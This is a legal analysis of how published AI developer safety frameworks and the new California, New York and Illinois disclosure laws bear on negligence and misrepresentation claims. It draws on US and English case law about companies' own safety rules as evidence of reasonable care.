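# Published AI safety frameworks as evidence of the standard of care in tort litigation

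## What are published AI safety frameworks, and what must someone who sues a developer prove?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California has required them of the largest developers since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Frameworks also matter in tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that others have caused, because lawyers have long used a company's own safety rules in court as evidence of how careful it should have been. A framework is similar to those rules, but the developer has published it and, in some states, must follow it.

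In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework promises that before any release, outside specialists will spend two weeks trying to get the new model to break into computer networks. With a competitor about to launch, the developer releases its model without this test. Some weeks later, a criminal with little technical skill uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and demands a ransom. A patient's emergency operation starts four hours late, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The patient sues the developer, and the patient's lawyer wants the jury to read the framework because it shows that the developer broke a public promise. How much this helps the patient depends partly on the framework's wording but mostly on what the patient has to prove.

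### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have the same basic structure. The developer names the kinds of severe harm that concern it, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. For each, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without extra protection. The developer tests its models and, when one reaches a threshold, adds safeguards, such as tighter security around the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can get the model to do. Frameworks usually also set out who oversees this process and how the company may revise the document.

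The frameworks vary considerably in what they commit companies to do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept, compared twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. A lawyer suing one of the three companies without deployment conditions could not have cited a promise in its framework to hold back a dangerous release.

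OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a fair example of current frameworks. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of capability for most of these categories. In the cyber category, a Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for instance by automating a whole attack against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can, among other things, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for manipulation and expects to rely more on monitoring after release.

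Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, and weighs the results alongside other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk enough. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

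Some of these commitments are much easier for a court to check than others. A court can use records to check whether OpenAI ran its evaluations before a release or wrote down a justification. Deciding whether a risk was "acceptable" or a safeguard "appropriate" takes judgment, and OpenAI describes its decision about thresholds as a holistic one based on all the available evidence. The undertaking in the hospital case, two weeks of outside testing before every release, is deliberately easy to check, but real frameworks also contain many commitments that require judgment.

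### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023. That framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is now at version 3.4. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks, and four more joined later. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies had adopted comparable frameworks by the time Anthropic released version 3.0, and the frameworks had become a foundation for regulation.

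California's first attempt at that regulation, SB 1047, failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, is much narrower. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the legislature dropped, including a requirement that developers be able to shut models down fully, yearly outside audits, and safety duties that began before training. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and it makes publishing safety frameworks mandatory. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers described publishing frameworks as already an "industry best practice" among the major developers, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

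Only a small group of companies, the "large frontier developers", must publish a framework. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois copied both thresholds, though New York exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

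A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

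The state laws differ more in their dates than in their duties. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the effective date of California's law. New York's governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies from January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to have a framework and to pay for a yearly independent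 audit begin only on January 1, 2028. From 2027, large developers need a disclosure statement on file with the state, giving ownership and contact details.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
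| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

None of the three statutes sets a required level of safety. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" the ten topics, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the difference in verbs may not matter in practice, and notes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. The words "in detail" could matter more to a plaintiff, because a detailed description gives the plaintiff more to hold the developer to. In all three states, though, the developer chooses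 what its framework says and must then follow it. The state attorney general enforces that duty through civil penalties.

The statutes are also about disasters. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a human criminal directed and that left one patient with brain damage falls far below that threshold. The patient's lawyer must therefore argue that reasonable care toward an individual also required a precaution that the developer wrote with catastrophes in mind.

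A developer may also have two safety frameworks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) uses its Frontier Governance Framework to address the legal requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own approach and includes practices that go beyond those requirements. The statutory duty to comply appears to attach to the compliance document, but an injured person may well find the more demanding promise in the voluntary one.

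### What the injured person has to prove

The patient's most natural claim is negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The patient must prove all four elements of negligence.

Duty means that the law required the developer to take reasonable care toward people in the patient's position. American courts generally recognise such a duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical injury, but they are more hesitant when a third person's crime was the immediate cause of the injury, as it was here. Breach means that the developer's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable company in its position would have done given the likelihood and seriousness of the harm and the burden of preventing it. The patient will argue that a reasonable developer would have done the testing, and that the best evidence of this is the developer's own framework,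 in which it promised the testing because it thought the testing necessary.

Causation may well be the hardest element to prove. The patient has to show that the injury would probably not have happened if the developer had taken care. That means showing that the two weeks of testing would probably have revealed the weakness, and that the developer would then have repaired the model or held it back. The claim may fail here if the criminal could just as easily have used a rival's model, even though the developer plainly broke its word. The patient must also show that the injury was closely enough related to the risk that made the conduct careless, which lawyers call proximate cause. The last element, harm, is easy to prove when the plaintiff has brain damage. It is much harder for a business that lost only money, because courts in negligence cases often refuse to compensate financial loss without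 personal injury or property damage.

To prove misrepresentation, the plaintiff must point to a false or misleading statement by the developer about something that matters. The plaintiff must show either that the developer knew the statement was false, which is fraud, or that it was careless about whether the statement was true, which is negligent misrepresentation. The plaintiff must also show reliance, meaning that they acted on the statement because they believed it, and that loss or injury followed.

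The hospital patient would struggle to prove this claim. "We will test every model" is a promise about the future, and breaking it later does not by itself make it a lie when the developer made it. A release announcement saying that the model had passed all the tests in the framework would instead be a false statement of fact. But the patient had probably never heard of the framework and did not rely on it. A business that read the document, chose the developer's model because of it and then suffered a loss would have a stronger claim.

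In an American civil trial, a judge and a jury usually divide these issues. The judge decides whether a duty exists, what evidence the jury may hear and what instructions on the law it receives. The judge can also end the case early if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. Otherwise, the jury decides whether the developer was careless, whether that carelessness caused the injury and how much money the plaintiff should get. The plaintiff usually must show that their account is more likely true than not, although many states demand stronger proof of fraud. In England, a judge alone decides nearly all negligence cases, so there is less worry about how a lay jury will judge a broken promise.

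### Evidence of breach and conclusive proof of breach

Much of the argument about frameworks in court depends on a distinction that is easy to miss when people say a broken promise "proves" someone was careless. Suppose the judge in the hospital case lets the jury see the framework and emails showing that the developer skipped the testing.

If the broken promise is evidence of breach, the jurors weigh it with the other evidence. The developer can call an expert to testify that two weeks of outside testing was more than a careful company needed, or that its in-house tests had checked for the same things. The jurors may believe the expert and find no breach, or they may decide that a company that announces a precaution and drops it to beat a competitor has been careless.

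If the broken promise were conclusive proof of breach, the judge would instruct the jury that skipping the test fell below the standard of care, and the expert's opinion on that point would no longer matter. An intermediate possibility is a presumption, which would require the jury to find breach unless the developer offered an adequate answer. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can have either effect. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits someone usually can't avoid a finding of breach by arguing that a reasonable person might have done the same.

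Even conclusive proof would settle only one element, and the patient would also have to address the criminal's role and the rival's model. Evidence that falls short of conclusive proof may still be what persuades a judge that a reasonable jury could find for the patient, and a defendant that faces a jury has a strong reason to settle.

Two questions follow for anyone who wants frameworks to make AI safer. The first is what a safety framework proves in court, either against a developer that ignored it or in favour of one that followed it. The second is how the prospect of that use affects the frameworks themselves, since developers decide how much to promise and may expect a jury to hear those promises.

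## Do courts measure a company against its own safety rules?

American courts measure a company against what a reasonable company would have done in its place. The company's own safety rules may help show what that was, but they don't replace the test. In most states, a jury can see these internal rules and decide how much they matter. Virginia courts usually exclude them from the trial. Courts disagree much less about common industry practice, which is also evidence of reasonable care and an easier starting point.

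### Custom and the cost of precautions

In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would have persuaded a careful captain to wait in harbour. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand found the owners liable anyway. Custom, the precautions that firms in an industry usually take, often matches reasonable care. But Hand observed that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, so courts must have the last word on what care requires.

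The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts applies Hand's approach both to companies that follow custom and to those that depart from it. Following custom is evidence that a company was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but the jury may find otherwise in either case. In practice, courts generally treat a failure to meet an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

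Even Virginia accepts evidence of custom. In 2003, railroad conductor John Wilson was riding on the side of a boxcar when his arm struck a fence post that leaned towards the track. An expert testified that railroads across the country kept fixed objects at least eight feet from a track's centre line, and Wilson won $330,000. On appeal, Justice Russell saw nothing wrong with the expert's account of industry practice (*Norfolk and Portsmouth Belt Line Railroad Company v. John R. Wilson*, 2008). The Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the judgment because the jury had also heard about clearance laws in 38 other states. None of those laws applied in Virginia, and Russell thought jurors' respect for legislation could mislead them.

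Hand later turned the idea behind *The T.J. Hooper* into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's burden with the expected loss it prevents.

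Suppose a tug company has a 2% chance each year of losing a $100,000 barge in a storm. A radio costs $500 a year and would cut the chance to 1%. It would save an average of $1,000 a year (1% of $100,000), twice its cost, so going without one is careless. Sending a second tug on every trip would cost another $3,000 a year and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, saving an average of only $500 a year. Under the formula, a reasonable company could do without the second tug, even if its own manual required one.

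Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and the parties seldom have exact figures. But lawyers argue about the same quantities when a company's manual comes up at trial. The plaintiff's lawyer will say that the company knew about the danger and could afford the precaution, and the company's lawyer will say that the manual required more than the law does.

### California: the jury may see the rule

In January 1962 a Los Angeles police officer, Abraham Weber, was driving to a suspected bank robbery with his siren on when he went through a red light at a junction where a building partly blocked his view, and hit a car. The other driver, Arthur Dillenbeck, died two days later. Weber estimated his speed at 30 miles per hour, but several witnesses estimated it at 40 to 60. Dillenbeck's wife and son sued the city and wanted the jury to see the police department's training bulletins. The bulletins stated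 that officers were seldom justified in driving faster than the speed limit, even in an emergency, and should slow to about 15 miles per hour when crossing a blind junction against the signal. The trial judge refused to let the jury see them, and the jury found for the city by ten votes to two.

The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles*, Justice Tobriner (1968) gave two reasons for admitting the bulletins. An employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment about which precautions are workable without interfering too much with the job, and it can help jurors apply the vague standard of "due care." The hearsay rule normally excludes out-of-court statements offered as true, but Tobriner treated the bulletins as the city's own admission, which is an exception.

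Tobriner also reasoned that an employee's disobeying a safety rule may itself be careless, whatever the rule requires. If so, a broken rule can be stronger evidence of carelessness than a departure from custom, because the employee has also ignored an explicit instruction. The argument applies better to an officer who disobeys a department than to a company whose managers decide to drop one of their own rules.

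The city objected that the bulletins were advice and left a lot to the officer's discretion. Tobriner thought the label unimportant as long as a directive showed specifically how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency, which a guideline that left room for judgment could do. But a rule so general that it merely repeated the duty to take care would be excluded, since the jury would learn nothing new from it. Justice Burke dissented. He saw the bulletins, which dated from 1949 and had cartoons in them, as lectures from which the majority had taken a few sentences out of context.

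Under *Dillenbeck* the jury can give a rule whatever weight it likes. The employer may explain that it wrote the rule out of excess caution. Tobriner's example was a bulletin that told officers to assume all other drivers were partially deaf and inattentive, with their windows closed and their radios on. The employer may also argue that the rule didn't fit the emergency.

*Dillenbeck* is still good law. The California Supreme Court followed it two years later in *Grudt v. City of Los Angeles*, a police shooting case, in a passage that the legal research company Alexi reproduces. The court held that the trial judge should not have struck the police manual's firearms rules as irrelevant. California's Evidence Code now prevents plaintiffs from treating a public agency's informal manual as a statute, but the same section does not affect its use as ordinary evidence.

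### Indiana: the rule is not the legal standard

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. Wal-Mart's store manual told staff to deal with spills immediately, use safety cones and never leave a spill unattended. Witnesses disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. Both sides agreed that the jury could see it, but they disputed the judge's instructions. The judge told the jurors that Wal-Mart's rules were evidence of the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The jury put Wright's losses at $600,000 and took off 30% for her share of the fault.

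The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright*, Justice Boehm (2002) found two mistakes in the jury instruction about Wal-Mart's rules. First, it assumed that the rules reflected the company's view of ordinary care, when Wal-Mart might have wanted clean floors to attract customers or protect its merchandise. Second, even if the rules did reflect that view, the jury had to apply an objective standard that did not depend on what Wal-Mart thought. Boehm noted that, for the same reason, a company's sincere belief that it is being careful is no defence if its conduct falls short, so following its own rules does not protect it either.

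*Wright* remains good law in Indiana. It restricts what judges and lawyers may tell a jury to do with a manual, though it does not stop plaintiffs from showing the jury one. A later appeal decision applied *Wright* to a school (Indiana Courts, 2010). The trial judge had given the jurors a list of the school's alleged failures and told them that the plaintiff had to prove only one. The appeal judges objected that the jury could have found the school negligent just because it had not put together a first-aid team, without asking whether reasonable care required one.

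Other states treat internal rules slightly differently. Boehm cited a Florida decision that lets juries see a company's rules if the judge expressly warns them that the rules are not a legal standard. New York's highest court is stricter. In a 1992 case that Boehm also cited, it held that breaking an internal rule cannot count as evidence of negligence when the rule demands more than reasonable care. A New York judge must therefore form a view about what reasonable care requires before deciding whether the jury may use the rule to answer that same question.

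### Virginia: the rule stays out

In *Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey* (1915), Justice Harrison held that the jury should not have seen a streetcar company's own operating rules, which the plaintiff had used against it at trial. Mrs Godsey was riding on the step of a crowded, moving streetcar when two men pushed in beside her and broke her grip, and she fell.

Harrison reasoned that the law sets a company's duty to other people, and that a company cannot change that duty by writing rules for its staff, which may require more or less than the law does. Mrs Godsey had not known about the rules either, so they could not have influenced what she did. Harrison applied the exclusion to both sides, so a company may not use its rules to prove that it was careful. Mrs Godsey would have lost anyway, because the court blamed her fall on the two men.

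Virginia's courts still apply *Godsey*. The Supreme Court of Virginia reaffirmed it in *Pullen v. Nickens* (1983), and Judge Huff relied on both decisions in *Estate of Sara A. McCorkle v. Erickson Senior Living, LLC* in March 2025. McCorkle, who had dementia, was burned in a shower at an assisted-living facility. She won $45,000 but appealed, partly because the trial judge had excluded the facility's protocol on care planning. Huff upheld the exclusion in an unpublished opinion, which does not bind later courts. Public bodies also benefit from the rule. The Court of Appeals of Virginia describes another case from 2025 in which a trial judge refused to let a family use the state health department's manual on private wells to establish the standard of care.

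A third Virginia case from 2025 closely resembles *Dillenbeck*. Jason Carr, a firefighter, drove a 54,000-pound rescue truck through a red light at a junction where a house blocked his view, and hit James Lee's car. A fire department directive required drivers to stop completely at every red light and make sure that all traffic had stopped. The trial judge kept the directive from the jury, which still found Carr grossly negligent and awarded Lee $500,000. The judge then set the verdict aside. Judge Petty (2025), in *James Lee v. Jason Carr*, restored the finding of liability and ordered a new trial on the amount of damages. He therefore did not need to decide whether the jury should have seen the directive. Lee had won on liability without it, because Carr had admitted that he could see neither the traffic light nor the cross traffic.

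Federal courts follow Virginia's rule when they hear claims under Virginia law. In *Hottle v. Beech Aircraft Corporation*, a small aeroplane crashed and killed its pilot, Douglas Hottle, after a mechanic fitted two control parts to the wrong sides. His widow argued that the manufacturer should have designed the parts so that nobody could swap them. She offered the company's engineering manual, which included a policy titled "Go right or no go", to show the industry's standard, the feasibility of a safer design and what the company knew. Judge Widener (1995) agreed that the manual was inadmissible even for those purposes, but acknowledged that most states admitted such documents.

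The exclusion has some gaps. In *Riverside Hospital v. Johnson* (2006), the Supreme Court of Virginia allowed a jury to see a hospital's staff orientation and training materials. The plaintiff had not offered them to set the standard of care, and her expert had consulted them in forming an opinion about it. Huff distinguished that case because none of the experts in McCorkle's trial had based their opinions on the protocol. *Your Company's Policies, Procedures and Safety Rules*, a note for companies by the defence lawyer Lenhart, adds that training materials may be admissible to prove gross negligence, meaning an utter disregard for other people's safety. That exception looks uncertain, because the trial judge excluded the directive even though Lee's claim was for gross negligence.

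### Does this evidence punish careful companies?

Harrison took the main argument for exclusion from an 1898 Minnesota case, *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway*. If plaintiffs could use a company's rules against it even when those rules ask more of its staff than the law requires, a careful company would be worse off in court than one with no rules, and companies would stop writing them. In *Wright*, Boehm made a milder version of the argument, that companies should be able to follow best practice without turning it into a legal minimum.

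Tobriner had two answers to this. Safety rules prevent accidents, so a company that drops them to avoid awkward evidence will probably face more claims overall. And a jury that hears the company's explanation doesn't have to punish it for extra caution. Both points are sensible, but neither Tobriner nor Harrison cited any evidence about how companies behave. Tobriner's argument also doesn't address the possibility that a company could keep its rules but make them vaguer. Under *Dillenbeck*, a specific rule can go to the jury but an instruction to "take appropriate care" cannot, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

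A company's own safety rule is better evidence of what the company knew and could do than of what reasonable care required. If the tug company's manual requires a second tug, the company evidently knew that storms sink barges and thought a second tug was practical. That helps the plaintiff prove that the company could foresee the danger and had a workable way to reduce it. But it doesn't prove that the benefit of a second tug justified the cost, and in the example above the benefit did not justify it.

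Evidence of what a defendant knew can still be relevant under an objective standard. Tobriner would have had the jury compare Weber with a reasonable driver who knew what Weber knew about sirens, including how poorly people around a corner can hear them. According to Huff, the Supreme Court of Virginia also considered a defendant's knowledge in *New Bay Shore Corp. v. Lewis* (1952), inferring from an amusement park's safety rules that the operator knew its merry-go-round could be dangerous. But neither side had disputed the evidence, so the court did not have to decide whether it was admissible.

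Harrison also compared safety rules to repairs made after an accident, which plaintiffs generally can't use to prove that the defendant was negligent. But the federal rule on repairs lets plaintiffs use them for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. A safety rule is also better evidence than a repair of what the company knew before the accident, because the company had already written the rule by then, while a repair may only show what the company learned from the accident. If courts took the comparison seriously, they would admit safety rules to prove feasibility and knowledge, which Widener declined to do in *Hottle*.

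The worry about punishing careful companies therefore supports Indiana's approach better than Virginia's. A judge can tell the jury that a company's rules may require more than the law does, and still let the jury learn what the company knew. The best argument for Virginia's approach is that jurors may still treat the company's rules as the legal standard. During jury selection, Wright's lawyer asked a potential juror how she would feel if she had not followed her own employer's handbook. The lawyer brought up Wal-Mart's manual in the opening statement and read from it at the end of the trial. The judge's caution may not change many jurors' minds after that.

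### When a promise creates a duty of its own

In the cases so far, the company already owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and its rule was evidence of what that duty required. A company can also take on a duty that it would not otherwise have had. In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Stewart* (1930), a railroad had kept a watchman at a road crossing, although no law required one. The watchman failed to give a warning, and a train hit a truck. A passenger in the truck, who knew of the watchman and had relied on him, sued for his injuries. The federal appeals court upheld his claim because the railroad could not simply withdraw a protection that it had led travellers to expect.

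Under the rule on voluntary undertakings in section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company that undertakes services it should recognise as necessary to protect another person must perform them with reasonable care. It is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk or if the harm happened because the other person relied on the undertaking.

Section 324A extends the duty to third parties. For instance, a firm that agrees to inspect a landlord's lifts may be liable to a tenant injured by a faulty lift. The tenant must show that the firm carelessly made the lift more dangerous, that it had taken over the landlord's own duty to the tenants, or that somebody relied on the inspections. The landlord's reliance is enough, so the tenant could win by showing that the landlord had cancelled its own safety checks.

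A safety rule is hard to treat as an undertaking for several reasons. A manual gives instructions to staff, and Boehm cited decisions from New York and from a federal court in Florida under which a company's internal policy does not by itself create a duty to outsiders. The Restatement (Second) also left open whether a promise is enough if the company never starts to carry it out. Finally, increased risk is measured against the risk the plaintiff would have faced if the company had never undertaken anything. A company that promises an extra inspection and then skips it therefore leaves most people no worse off than if it had promised nothing, unless somebody relied on the promise and dropped another precaution.

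Even if the plaintiff's argument succeeds, the company owes only reasonable care in carrying out what it undertook, not exact performance of its promise. A jury could decide that an inspection that differed from the one promised, or happened slightly later, was good enough.

### Does publishing a rule change its weight?

Most of these cases were about documents that companies and public bodies wrote for their own staff. A published safety framework has a wider audience, which affects some of the courts' reasons more than others.

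Publication matters for an undertaking because people can rely only on promises they know about. It also weakens one of Harrison's reasons in *Godsey*, that the plaintiff had not known about the rules. But his other reasons would apply equally to a rule on a company's website. The law would still set the standard of care, and companies would still have a motive to promise less. A plaintiff in Virginia who had read the rule and acted on it would have a better argument than Mrs Godsey but might still lose.

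In California, publication makes little difference to whether the jury may see a rule. Tobriner assumed that Dillenbeck had not relied on the police department's training, and admitted the bulletins anyway. Publication could make the rule more or less persuasive, though. A company may think harder about a rule it announces to the public, which would make the rule better evidence of what the company considered necessary. Or it may announce an ambitious rule to impress customers and regulators, which is close to Boehm's point about clean floors.

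Publication can also help a plaintiff prove custom. If most firms in an industry publish the same precaution, an expert can compare their documents and then check whether the firms actually take it. The expert must check because custom depends on what firms usually do, not on what they announce. Such evidence could be especially useful in Virginia, where Wilson's expert could describe the practice of the whole railroad industry. In *Hottle*, too, the jury heard testimony about a general industry standard for designing flight controls, although it never saw the manufacturer's manual.

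### English law

England has no reported decision on whether an AI developer breached its standard of care by ignoring its own safety rules, but it has recent guidance on AI and negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, issued a legal statement on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind the courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out.

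In *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman summarises the taskforce's view that courts deciding the standard of care will probably look at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested its model. This is close to the American treatment of custom. The list does not include a company's own rules, but nothing in it suggests that a judge would have to ignore them.

The taskforce comes closer to the American argument when it discusses duty. It thinks a company that builds an application on an AI model may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already issued updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, because a company could then increase its legal exposure by trying to make its product safer. But the firm expects other incentives to outweigh this disincentive. A company that stops issuing updates makes an accident more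 likely, and if a court decides that it owed a duty anyway, its failure to issue them may put it in breach.

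## What do the disclosure laws change for private lawsuits?

The disclosure laws do not let an injured person sue a developer just for breaking its safety framework. But they leave ordinary negligence and misrepresentation claims in place, and may make some of them easier to prove. A developer that breaks its promises can now also violate a statute, and large developers must publish information about their testing that a plaintiff's lawyer can use.

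### Who can enforce the laws

A large developer risks a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement that the law forbids, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. In all three states, the attorney general sues for these penalties, and the laws give none of the money to people who were hurt.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
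| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Private right of action for breaking a framework | Not mentioned | Statute creates none | Statute creates none |
| Duties and remedies under other laws | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Legislative finding on "due care" | Yes | Yes | No |

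Illinois copied New York's penalties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and also applies them to a developer that skips its yearly audit. California's maximum was $10 million until lawmakers cut it to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A jury could award far more than that to one patient who needs lifelong care, so a developer may worry more about a private lawsuit than about the penalty.

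California's SB 53 does not say whether people injured by a model can sue under it, which probably favours developers. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a statute gives private people a right to sue only if lawmakers clearly intended it to. The Legislature did provide for private lawsuits elsewhere in SB 53, where a safety employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees, but it wrote nothing similar for people injured by a model.

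A plaintiff in California may also be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. It lets people who have lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law, even one that gives them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim based on a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the part that let private parties sue. But a private plaintiff can win only an injunction or the return of money, so such a claim would be more useful to a business that paid for a model than to the patient in the hospital case.

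All three statutes also contain a savings clause, a provision that preserves other law, in almost the same words. Under these clauses, the statute's duties add to any other duties, excuse nobody from them, and do not limit existing rights or remedies. A developer therefore can't argue that a disclosure law has replaced its duty to take reasonable care. New York's consumer law, for example, lets private people sue over deceptive business practices, though only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones, as Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026) explains. The RAISE Act does not change the private right to sue. California and Illinois bar cities and counties from passing their own rules for frontier developers, but this doesn't affect negligence law, which comes from the state.

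New York's enforcement section, *Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. The developer in the hospital case could blame the criminal or the hospital's weak security. Ordinary tort law already allows that argument, so the clause may change little. But the attorney general can collect a penalty without proving that anyone was harmed, so the clause suggests that New York lawmakers expected lawsuits over injuries.

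### The duty to follow a framework and tell the truth about it

Before these laws, a developer that broke a promise in its framework did not necessarily break the law. If the developer in the hospital case promised outside testing in the framework it published under SB 53, it violated the statute by skipping the test.

The duty to comply is only as demanding as the framework, which the developer can revise as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. A developer might delete a testing requirement on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the developer must comply with the framework on its website until it posts the revised one. The statutes don't settle the point, so when and why a developer revised its framework could matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

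No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. "Materially" excludes trivial errors. A smaller developer that breaks the ban faces no civil penalty under these laws, because their penalty sections apply only to large developers.

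A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer mistakenly announces that it has finished every test in its framework. If it relied on a signed report from a reputable testing firm that turns out to have invented the results, the exception probably protects it. If an executive sincerely believed that the tests were finished but never asked anyone, the statement was perhaps not reasonable, and the developer could owe a penalty.

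The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement or lost anything because of it, which a private plaintiff usually must prove in a misrepresentation claim. Catastrophic risk means mass casualties or huge property losses, so the ban would not normally cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers unless the developer also claimed that its framework covered the matter.

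### How much the "due care" finding matters

In the last of SB 53's opening findings, lawmakers declared that they wanted more transparency, but that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains almost the same sentence, while Illinois's law has no findings.

The sentence does not itself impose a duty of care. It is in an introductory section of the bill, outside the part added to the Business and Professions Code. The California Supreme Court explained in *People v. Canty* (2004) that judges may use such statements to interpret a statute, but that they do not create rights or widen the statute's scope. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore seems to go too far when it describes SB 53's catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate, since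 the law sets no required level of safety. The vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

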